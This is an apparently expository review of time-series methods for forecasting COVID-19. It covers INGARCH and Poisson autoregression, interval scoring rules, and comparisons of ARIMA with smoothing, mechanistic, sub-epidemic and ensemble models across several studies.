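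In their comparison of ARIMA and neural networks, Mahmud and colleagues tested the three Malaysian series for changes in the variance of the residuals. The test statistic was significant for cases (2.92) and deaths (68.01) but not for recoveries (1.31, p = 0.24). It appears to be the one that the Python package statsmodels prints, which is the variance of the last third of the residuals divided by that of the first third. If so, the typical error in deaths became about eight times as large. Such a test can detect a change in variance between the start and end of a series, but it cannot show that yesterday's error helps predict the size of today's.

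Treating a GARCH persistence ($\alpha+\beta$) near 1 as a sign of a break, as de Oliveira and colleagues did, has a further problem. When they allowed separate low-variance and high-variance regimes for confirmed cases, $\alpha+\beta$ was 0.9994 in one regime and 0.9998 in the other. If switches between these regimes had caused the high persistence, it should have fallen once the model included them. The regimes may have missed some breaks, or the persistence may have another source.

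### Integer-valued GARCH

Some COVID-19 papers use a model called integer-valued GARCH, or INGARCH, which does something quite different from ordinary GARCH. It assumes that each day's count follows a discrete distribution, usually the Poisson, which describes the number of independent events in a fixed period. As Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Systematic Review of INGARCH Models for Integer-Valued Time Series*, the expected count depends on past counts and past expected counts. With one lag of each, the model is

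$$X_t \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_t), \qquad \lambda_t = \omega + \alpha X_{t-1} + \beta\lambda_{t-1}.$$

The second equation looks like GARCH(1,1), with the count in place of the squared error. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so $\lambda_t$ is also the conditional variance. *An ensemble approach to short-term forecast of COVID-19 intensive care occupancy* (2020), which used such models for Italian regions, gives this as the reason for the name but notes that the terminology is disputed.

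After a forecast error, INGARCH moves its next central forecast in the direction of the error, while ordinary GARCH changes only the variance. Suppose $\omega=5$, $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.35$, and an INGARCH model's forecast was 100 cases. If 150 arrive, its forecast for the next day is $5+90+35=130$. If only 50 arrive, the forecast is 70. Ordinary GARCH would change the variance by the same amount in both cases.

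In this respect INGARCH is closer to ARIMA. Writing the forecast error as $e_t = X_t-\lambda_t$ and substituting it into the equation gives

$$X_t = \omega + (\alpha+\beta)X_{t-1} + e_t - \beta e_{t-1},$$

which has the form of an ARMA(1,1). If $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1, forecasts return to a long-run mean, here 100 cases. If the sum is 1.1, expected cases eventually grow by 10% a day. Researchers usually require a sum below 1 so that the series is stationary, which makes the basic model a poor description of an epidemic that is growing exponentially.

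The Poisson assumption makes forecast intervals too narrow when case counts are large. With 10,000 expected cases, a 95% interval extends only about 2% either side of the forecast, so an ordinary weekend dip would fall far outside it. Other distributions, such as the negative binomial, allow a larger variance. In *Time-Varying Dispersion Integer-Valued GARCH Models*, Barreto-Souza, Piancastelli and colleagues (2022) also give the dispersion, which controls the extra variance, its own equation. The mean can then stay constant while the variance changes, as in ordinary GARCH. They applied the model to weekly measles cases in Germany.

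### Poisson models of COVID-19 cases

Roy and Karmakar (2020), in *Analyzing initial stage of COVID-19 transmission through Bayesian time-varying model*, let the INGARCH coefficients change smoothly over time. They fitted this model to daily cases from 23 January to 14 April 2020 in three countries and three smaller areas. They also fitted a time-varying Poisson autoregression, which drops the past expected counts and uses the last ten actual counts. The table shows the typical error, in cases, of several models. The last row, calculated from the case totals in the paper, is the expected error if the counts were Poisson and the model predicted their mean exactly.

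| Model | US | Spain | Italy | Hubei | New York City | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying Poisson autoregression | 1,093 | 621 | 497 | 1,551 | 364 | 75 |
| Time-varying INGARCH(1,1) | 3,181 | 608 | 651 | 1,485 | 388 | 68 |
| Time-varying autoregression, normal errors | 1,161 | 661 | 581 | 1,724 | 457 | 81 |
| INGARCH(1,1), fixed coefficients | 6,674 | 1,048 | 1,119 | 1,711 | 553 | 84 |
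| Expected error for Poisson counts | 86 | 46 | 44 | 29 | 36 | 11 |

Letting the coefficients vary reduced INGARCH's errors everywhere, and by half in the United States. However, all these errors are in-sample, and the Poisson autoregression estimates 11 coefficient curves from 83 daily counts, so its close fit is unsurprising. The autoregression with normal errors fits nearly as well, which suggests that the flexible coefficients matter more than the count distribution.

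Even the best model's error is about six times the Poisson value in Seoul and 13 times in the United States. Prediction intervals based on the Poisson distribution would therefore have been far too narrow.

Roy and Karmakar keep the sum of the INGARCH coefficients below 1 at all times, so sustained growth has to come largely from a rising intercept curve. That curve ends on the last day of data, so a forecaster must also assume how it continues, which again means guessing how transmission will change.

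In their autoregression for the United States and Italy, the count six days earlier mattered more than the counts from the previous one or two days, which they linked to an incubation period of about six days. In a later paper, *Time-varying auto-regressive models for count time-series* (2020), they found that lags 6, 7 and 8 were important in New York City and gave a similar explanation. But a weekly reporting cycle can produce the same lags. Kamalov and Thabtah found correlations at lags 6, 7 and 8 in the Emirates and attributed them to a seven-day pattern. *Time-Varying Poisson Autoregression* (2022) includes separate terms for the days of the week in its model of Italian cases, which helps distinguish the two explanations.

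According to *Temporal dynamics for areal unit-based co-occurrence COVID-19 trajectories*, Agosto and Giudici found that Poisson autoregression had lower errors than an exponential model on early data from China, Iran, South Korea and Italy. They used those errors to select a model, so the result may reflect in-sample fit. The autoregression also had the usual advantage of starting from recent counts.

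Alzahrani (2022), in *A log linear Poisson autoregressive model to understand COVID-19 dynamics*, compared the approach directly with ARIMA, using Saudi daily cases. The logarithmic version of the model replaces the expected-count equation with

$$\ln\lambda_t = \alpha+\beta\ln(1+X_{t-1})+\gamma\ln\lambda_{t-1}.$$

It keeps the expected count positive even if a coefficient is negative. Alzahrani reports that it outperformed ARIMA(4,1,5) on every measure.

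| Model | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear Poisson autoregression | 5,210.2 | 172.1 | 38.02 |
| ARIMA(4,1,5) | 6,012.1 | 275.32 | 39.49 |

These scores cannot all be right, because RMSE can never be smaller than MAE on the same forecasts. The Poisson model's lead is 13%, 37% or 4%, depending on the column used. Alzahrani also gives conflicting end dates for the data, January 2022 and 10 June 2021, and describes 31 October to 29 November 2021 as both the period used to fit the models and the period they forecast.

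The estimated coefficients are another reason for doubt. The value of $\beta$ is −0.107, so an unexpectedly high count today lowers the forecast for tomorrow, when one would expect it to raise the forecast for a contagious disease. With $\alpha=0.771$ and $\gamma$ almost exactly 1, the model's forecasts settle near 1,330 cases a day whatever the current trend. Alzahrani nevertheless interprets the positive $\gamma$ as a sign that expected cases are increasing.

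## Comparisons repeated over many dates, and forecasts made in real time

Which model forecasts best in a single test period often depends on whether cases were rising, level or falling. Researchers can reduce this dependence by fitting each model to the data up to one date, forecasting the following days, then moving the date forward and repeating the process. A few COVID-19 studies did this through several waves. Some teams also published their forecasts before anyone knew the outcome.

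### Why the forecast origin should move

Suppose daily cases grow by 10% a day until a peak and then fall by 5% a day, with no noise. Every day, two forecasters predict the number of cases a week later. One makes a naive forecast, and the other assumes that the average growth rate of the last seven days will continue. The table gives the average size of their errors in the logarithm of cases, where an error of 0.67 means the forecast was off by a factor of about two.

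| Forecast origins | Naive forecast | Last week's growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 21 days before the peak | 0.67 | 0 |
| Within six days of the peak | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 7 to 21 days after the peak | 0.36 | 0 |
| All 43 days | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Over all 43 origins, the growth-rate forecast is much better on average than the naive forecast. But all its errors fall in the two weeks around the peak, when a health authority most needs a warning. A test that left out those weeks would make the growth-rate forecast look perfect, even though the naive forecast does better during them. An evaluation should therefore report results by phase as well as overall.

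Repeating a forecast from many dates adds less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because the forecast periods overlap. If a team makes 30-day forecasts every week, successive forecasts share 23 days, and one unexpected surge makes four or five of them inaccurate. The forecast dates also have to span different phases of the epidemic, because even fifty forecasts made during one long rise only test how well a model forecasts a rise.

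### Scores for prediction intervals

Coverage alone is a poor measure of a prediction interval, because a forecaster can always raise it by making the interval wider. The interval score, also called the Winkler score, charges for width and for misses. If the interval runs from $l$ to $u$ and is meant to contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

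Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.05, so each case by which the outcome misses the interval adds 40 points. Raising the upper limit by one case adds one point for width but removes 40 points whenever the outcome lies above the limit. This lowers the expected score only if the outcome has more than a 1-in-40 chance of lying above the limit. The best interval therefore leaves a 2.5% chance on each side, which gives it a 95% chance of containing the outcome.

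Another common score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), uses the whole forecast distribution. If $F(y)$ is the forecast probability of a count no higher than $y$, and $x$ is the outcome, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int \left[F(y) - \mathbf{1}(y \ge x)\right]^2 dy,$$

where the second term is 1 when $y$ is at least $x$ and 0 otherwise. For a forecast that consists of a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

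The two scores can differ greatly for the same forecast. In the earlier GARCH example, cases had just begun to fall when the model forecast 271 cases for a week later. The actual count was 97. The 95% interval was 232 to 317 with a constant variance and 194 to 378 with GARCH. The table gives the scores of both intervals for that outcome and for an outcome equal to the forecast.

| Score | Outcome | Constant variance | GARCH |
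|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval score | 97 | 5,485 | 4,064 |
| 95% interval score | 271 | 85 | 184 |
| CRPS of log cases | 97 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| CRPS of log cases | 271 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

After the turn, GARCH improves the interval score by 26% but the CRPS by only 5%, because the CRPS depends mostly on how far the outcome is from the central forecast. If that forecast had been right, GARCH would have received about twice the penalty on either measure. Its wider interval gives a better average interval score if a miss this large happens more than about once in 15 forecasts.

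Many COVID-19 evaluations use the weighted interval score (WIS), which combines the absolute error of the median forecast $m$ with the scores of $K$ intervals at different levels:

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

The weighted interval score (WIS) equals the absolute error when all the intervals shrink to the median. It is therefore measured in cases, and large waves dominate its average. Scoring the logarithm of cases avoids this, but a forecast of double the actual count then receives the same penalty in a small outbreak as in a large one.

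### Regression and ARIMA in an English county

In *Forecasting COVID-19 daily cases using phone call data*, Rostami-Tabar and Rendon-Sanchez (2020) compared automatically selected ARIMA and exponential smoothing models with two regressions on past cases, one of which also used calls to NHS 111, the English health advice line. They used daily cases from a county in the East Midlands from 18 March to 19 September 2020. They moved the forecast origin through the last 30% of the series, and at each origin they re-estimated the models and forecast up to 21 days ahead.

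| Model | MAE | RMSE | 95% interval score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 17.9 | 24.1 | 178 | 14.6 |
| Exponential smoothing | 18.1 | 23.6 | 184 | 14.6 |
| Regression on past cases | 15.8 | 21.5 | 150 | 12.8 |
| Regression on past cases and calls | 14.2 | 19.4 | 101 | 11.1 |

ARIMA and exponential smoothing performed almost equally, as they had in Ahmad's study of 187 countries. Both regressions beat them, which contradicts the claim that ARIMA is better than regression. However, these regressions were closer to autoregressions than to trend regressions, because they used a trend, a weekend term and the logarithms of case counts from up to 21 days earlier.

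The regressions also had an advantage because Rostami-Tabar and Rendon-Sanchez chose the predictors that gave the lowest out-of-sample RMSE, apparently on the same days that they used for the final comparison. They did not tune the ARIMA and smoothing models this way.

The test covered about eight weeks, and the errors were mostly in one direction. ARIMA's mean error was 13.1 cases, almost three-quarters of its mean absolute error. According to the paper, this means ARIMA forecast too many cases. But in the software used for the test, a positive error normally means the forecast was too low, which would fit the start of England's second wave.

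### Mechanistic and statistical models in six US states

In *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023) asked whether knowledge of how a disease spreads improves short-term forecasts. They used daily cases from Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York. On each of 51 Sundays between March 2020 and March 2021, they fitted five models to the previous two months of data and forecast the next 14 days. They added up the daily forecasts by week and scored each week separately, using the CRPS of log incidence.

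Two of the models were mechanistic, which means that they represent how infections cause further infections. Both use the renewal equation,

$$E[I_t] = R_t \sum_j w_j I_{t-j},$$

in which the expected number of new infections depends on past infections $I_{t-j}$, on how infectious those people are after $j$ days ($w_j$), and on the reproduction number $R_t$, the average number of people each case infects. The simpler model, EpiEstim, estimated $R_t$ from the last seven days and used that estimate for the whole forecast. The other, EpiNow2, let $R_t$ vary, allowed for the delay between infection and reporting, and adjusted for weekdays.

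The three statistical models modelled log incidence. The first was a seasonal ARIMA model of the change from a week earlier, with one autoregressive and one moving-average term. The second was Prophet, which fits a trend whose slope can change at many points. The third was a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby days have similar values. It combined a slow trend, short-term variation and a weekly pattern.

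| Model | Overall score | Prediction intervals | Forecast bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Best | Somewhat too wide | Too low |
| Seasonal ARIMA | Middle | Too narrow | Little |
| EpiEstim | Middle | Too narrow | Too high |
| EpiNow2 | Middle | Too wide, especially in the second week | Little |
| Prophet | Worst | Too narrow | Little |

Seasonal ARIMA therefore did about as well as the mechanistic models, and in the second week its performance was not statistically significantly different from that of the Gaussian process. Banholzer and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the disease did not improve short-term forecasts. They did not include a naive forecast, so we cannot tell from the study how much skill any of the models had.

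They tried several versions of each model, picked the one with the best overall score, and then compared the models on the same forecasts they had used to pick it. This would normally give an advantage to the models with the most versions, but they found that the choice of version made little difference.

To compare results by phase, they labelled each part of the state epidemics by hand as exponential growth, slower growth, plateau, slower decline or exponential decline. The Gaussian process did particularly well in both kinds of decline because it anticipated the peak and the fall in cases sooner than the other models. This may be partly because such a model drifts back towards an average away from the data, which lowers the forecast when cases are unusually high. That drift could also explain why it tended to forecast too few cases overall.

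Most models of both kinds overestimated Arizona's January 2021 peak two weeks ahead and did not forecast the decline that followed. Even one week ahead, the prediction intervals from seasonal ARIMA and Prophet did not contain the peak. The seasonal ARIMA model forecasts that the week-on-week change will return to its average over the previous two months, so during a winter surge it predicts further growth. EpiEstim cannot forecast a peak either, because the renewal equation gives endless growth when the reproduction number is held constant above 1.

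Banholzer and colleagues also tested whether the models could warn of sharp rises. They defined a hotspot as an increase of at least 25% in a week and left out weeks with fewer than 70 new cases per 100,000 people. They measured how often a model gave a higher hotspot probability to a real hotspot than to a week that wasn't one. Prophet did best, followed by the Gaussian process and seasonal ARIMA, and the mechanistic models did worse. Prophet could have the worst overall score and still do best here because this test only measures how well a model ranks weeks by risk, and doesn't penalise it for forecasting far too many cases.

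### Ten models in three US waves

In *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (June 2026), Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues forecast daily US cases in the waves of summer 2020, winter 2020–21 and late summer 2021. They compared ARIMA with exponential growth and included the naive forecast. In one design, they fitted ten models to ten days of data and forecast the next five or ten days. In the other, they started with 30 days of data, increased this in steps to 80, and forecast ten or 30 days ahead. For each wave, design and horizon, they made forecasts from six dates, spaced ten days apart.

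The ARIMA model was always ARIMA(1,1,0) with a constant, fitted to raw counts. The exponential growth model started from the latest count and used the average growth rate of the last seven days. The random walk with drift did the same with the average daily change. The table shows the average WIS in thousands of cases, and lower is better.

| Wave, data window, horizon | ARIMA | Exponential growth | Random walk with drift | Holt's method | Simple exponential smoothing | Naive |
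|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ten days, 5 days | 7.2 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| 1, ten days, 10 days | 8.1 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| 1, growing, 10 days | 6.8 | 8.8 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 1, growing, 30 days | 13.3 | 23.3 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| 2, ten days, 5 days | 17.7 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 25.4 | 15.9 | 19.3 |
| 2, ten days, 10 days | 19.2 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 32.9 | 21.9 | 22.0 |
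| 2, growing, 10 days | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.3 | 20.0 | 25.8 | 22.7 |
| 2, growing, 30 days | 43.9 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 39.8 | 40.8 | 29.7 |
| 3, ten days, 5 days | 63.1 | 52.6 | 52.7 | 61.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 |
| 3, ten days, 10 days | 56.6 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 64.1 | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| 3, growing, 10 days | 45.4 | 46.6 | 45.4 | 33.5 | 43.9 | 46.1 |
| 3, growing, 30 days | 57.5 | 72.5 | 46.7 | 32.2 | 46.5 | 43.2 |
| Average | 30.0 | 33.0 | 27.6 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 26.5 |

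ARIMA beat exponential growth in 10 of the 12 settings, losing only in the third wave with ten-day windows, at both horizons. Daily counts in that wave fluctuated strongly and had several sharp spikes, and a ten-day window may have suited ARIMA badly. ARIMA's constant is roughly the average daily change over the window, so it depends on the difference between the last day and the day nine days earlier. The exponential model compares the last day with the same weekday a week earlier, which cancels a stable weekly pattern.

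ARIMA and exponential growth were more evenly matched when only their central forecasts were compared. ARIMA had the lower RMSE in seven settings and exponential growth in five. Exponential growth had the lower error in all three waves at five days, and ARIMA did in all three at 30 days, which is consistent with growth continuing for a few days more often than for a month.

But ARIMA beat the naive forecast in only four settings, three of them in the winter wave. At 30 days it did worse every time, with a WIS 33% to 48% higher than the naive forecast's, presumably because it kept extrapolating a drift after the trend had changed. In Alabama, which Karami and colleagues analysed separately, the pattern was the same in the first two waves. ARIMA beat exponential growth in all eight settings and the naive forecast in three.

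Simple exponential smoothing did better than ARIMA in nine of the 12 national settings and had the best average of the ten models. It averages over recent days, so its forecasts are less likely to start from an unusual count. Holt's method beat ARIMA in every setting with a growing window but lost in five of the six with ten-day windows, where it had little data for estimating a slope. Both smoothing methods are special cases of ARIMA, so the results are evidence against one fixed model, ARIMA(1,1,0), rather than the whole family. That model has no weekly term and no moving-average term to reduce the effect of a bad count.

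The comparison also included two compartmental models and three growth curves. On average, the better compartmental model scored 26.4, close to the naive forecast's score. The growth curves did much worse. ARIMA beat the generalised logistic and Richards curves in all 12 settings and the Gompertz curve in ten. With ten days of data, the generalised logistic curve's intervals became narrower as the horizon lengthened, and in the first wave its 95% intervals contained only 12% of the outcomes at the ten-day horizon. Both results would be expected if the curve often levelled off too soon and forecast almost no further cases.

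Karami and colleagues made 300 copies of each data window, added random noise of about 20% to each count, and refitted every model to every copy. They based their forecast intervals on the spread of the resulting forecasts, which is not how ARIMA software normally produces them. These intervals reflect uncertainty about the past data but apparently leave out the random errors of future days, because the naive forecast's interval is as wide at 30 days as at ten. ARIMA's 95% intervals contained 74% of the outcomes on average, and between 42% and 100% depending on the setting.

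The added noise also explains much of exponential growth's poor score at long horizons. The model multiplies any error in the growth rate by the number of days ahead. With 20% noise in each count, its 95% interval after 30 days runs from about 1/14 of the central forecast to 14 times it. In the winter wave, the average interval was 1.6 million daily cases wide.

The main purpose of the study was to combine the ten models and adjust their weights as conditions changed. The methods come from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while playing them. The EXP3 algorithm starts with equal weights and raises the weight of models that match the recent data well. The ε-greedy algorithm usually picks the model with the smallest error so far, but picks one at random with probability ε.

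The best combination, a version of EXP3, had an average WIS of 24.4, about 3% below simple exponential smoothing. It beat the naive forecast in six of the 12 settings. Its intervals improved more, containing 91% of the outcomes, compared with 53% for simple exponential smoothing. This version of EXP3 draws a model at random for each day of each simulated forecast, so its intervals reflect the differences between the models' forecasts.

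The algorithms were less adaptive than their name suggests. The paper sets ε to $\sqrt{K/m}$, where $K$ is the number of models and $m$ the number of days in the data window. Half of the settings used ten models and ten days, which makes ε equal to 1, so ε-greedy chose its models entirely at random. The algorithms also learned from how closely each model fitted the data window, not from earlier forecasts.

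### Sub-epidemic models

Single growth curves fail when an epidemic has several waves. Chowell, Dahal and colleagues (2022), in *An ensemble n-sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic trajectories*, instead added up overlapping outbreaks, which they call sub-epidemics. Each follows a generalised logistic curve,

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r\,C^p\left(1-\frac{C}{K}\right),$$

where $C$ is the running total, $K$ its ceiling and $r$ the growth parameter. The exponent $p$ lets early growth range from a constant number per day ($p=0$) to exponential ($p=1$). A new sub-epidemic starts when the total of the previous one passes a threshold. Two overlapping curves can produce a plateau or a second peak, which one curve cannot.

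They forecast daily COVID-19 deaths in the United States, not cases. Every week from 20 April 2020 to 28 February 2022, they fitted the models to the previous 90 days and forecast 10, 20 and 30 days ahead, which gave 98 forecasts per horizon over five waves. Their models had up to two sub-epidemics. They picked the four best versions by AICc and also averaged two, three and four of them. They compared these with two automatically selected ARIMA models, one for raw counts and one for logged counts.

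| 30-day forecasts of daily deaths | Average WIS |
|---|---|
| Sub-epidemic models and their combinations | 378 to 421 |
| Better ARIMA model | 439 |
| Worse ARIMA model | 767 |

The sub-epidemic models also had better coverage than ARIMA at all three horizons. The combination of four versions beat the logged ARIMA model in 65 of the 98 forecasts and the raw one in 68. When the sub-epidemic models were fitted to past data, their 95% intervals contained 97% of the observations on average and their WIS was about 247. The WIS was 53% to 71% higher for 30-day forecasts, so as usual the close fit was a poor guide to forecast error.

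The lead over the better ARIMA model was between 4% and 14%. Chowell and colleagues did not report a naive forecast for comparison. In Karami and colleagues' study, which used case data, the naive forecast beat ARIMA by more than 14% at 30 days, so beating ARIMA at this horizon may not require much skill.

The data preparation may also have helped the sub-epidemic models. Chowell and colleagues fitted them to a seven-day average centred on each day. If they applied the paper's formula as written, the averages for the last three days before a forecast included deaths from the forecast period. The formula doesn't show a shorter average for those days, though the software may have used one. Their ARIMA equation has no weekly term, which is a disadvantage if they fitted it to unsmoothed deaths.

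A later comparison, *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks*, found larger gains for the 2022–2023 mpox epidemic, which rose and then faded, a pattern that suits a growth curve with an upper limit. For the United States, an equally weighted combination of sub-epidemic models had a mean absolute error 51% to 61% lower than ARIMA's and a WIS 45% to 61% lower, depending on the forecast horizon. The combination's 95% prediction intervals contained 87% to 88.5% of the outcomes.

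### Forecasts published before the outcome

All of these comparisons used data that authorities had already revised. A forecaster working in real time has to use the first version of recent counts, which may be incomplete, and cannot choose the model after seeing which one worked.

Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, were among the first to publish forecasts of the pandemic. They repeatedly forecast total confirmed cases worldwide ten days ahead, using exponential smoothing because it had done well in forecasting competitions and suits short series. When they wrote the paper, they had 50 daily totals, from 22 January to 11 March 2020.

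During those 50 days, growth slowed in mid-February, then became exponential again as cases increased in South Korea, Iran and Europe. A global total combines epidemics at different stages, so a slowdown in one country can hide the start of rapid growth in others. A method that extrapolates the total would have projected the February slowdown forward until the new outbreaks were large enough to affect it. Rostami-Tabar and Rendon-Sanchez note that Petropoulos and Makridakis acknowledged the limits of their models and attributed them to strong government interventions and the accuracy of the data.

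The largest real-time test was the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from universities, companies and government bodies and combined them into an ensemble. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made between July 2020 and December 2021 for one to four weeks ahead. The baseline was a naive forecast that used last week's cases as its central prediction for each of the next four weeks.

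Only seven of 22 models had a better WIS than this baseline for states and territories, and eleven did for the country as a whole. Six beat it at both levels, including the Hub's ensemble and the Los Alamos model that the Oxford team had compared with its own forecasts. According to the paper's abstract, most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, but this does not match the count for states.

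Larger populations were generally easier to forecast. Only two models, the Hub's ensemble and another ensemble, did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory. Combining models evidently made the forecasts more consistent, much as it improved the intervals in Karami and colleagues' study.

Most teams were also far too confident. Only one model's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of the outcomes at every geographical level, and the worst contained 23%. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of them.

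The forecasts were worst when cases changed quickly in either direction. Fewer than half of the 95% intervals contained the outcome in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020 this was true even of the ensemble's one-week forecasts. The national ensemble missed a large fall in cases in January 2021 and a large rise in December 2021. Both times, only the one-week interval contained the outcome. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had published the ensemble forecasts, stopped doing so in December 2021.

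Models other than ARIMA therefore also fail at turning points. The Hub's models had very different structures and assumptions, and many used data besides past cases. Seven included data on hospital admissions, seven on people's movements and 12 on demography. Three assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. One of those three, from Columbia University, was among the six models that beat the baseline at both levels, but the other two were not.

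Banholzer and colleagues describe a related study in which volunteers' combined forecasts of COVID-19 cases were more accurate than those of mechanistic models, which often predicted too many cases at a peak. They suggest that people can take account of a new restriction as it comes into force.

### ARIMA's standing in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly use ARIMA as a benchmark or as one part of a combined forecast, and the 2025 study of Malaysian data used it as both. Karami and colleagues included ARIMA as one of ten components in their ensembles. ARIMA had the best WIS in one of the 12 settings, the ten-day forecasts from short windows in winter 2020–21, but on average it ranked behind the naive forecast and both forms of exponential smoothing.

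*Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, from July 2026, tested 14 autoregressive, statistical and mechanistic models on simulated outbreaks. The simulator, Covasim, represents individuals and their contacts, and the researchers varied its settings to produce hospitalisation curves of many shapes. They forecast seven and 14 days ahead and ranked the models for each forecast by RMSE and WIS. Every model came first in some forecasts and last in others.

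With enough forecasts, even a poor model will sometimes rank first, so a model's usual rank is more informative. Bayesian regression tended to rank higher and a vector autoregression lower, so using several series did not guarantee a better forecast.

Simulated outbreaks provide far more turning points than the real pandemic did, but the results depend on how closely the simulations resemble real epidemics and reporting. Karami and colleagues used real counts, but their last test period ended in autumn 2021. Neither study tested ARIMA forecasts of the COVID-19 waves of 2025 and 2026.
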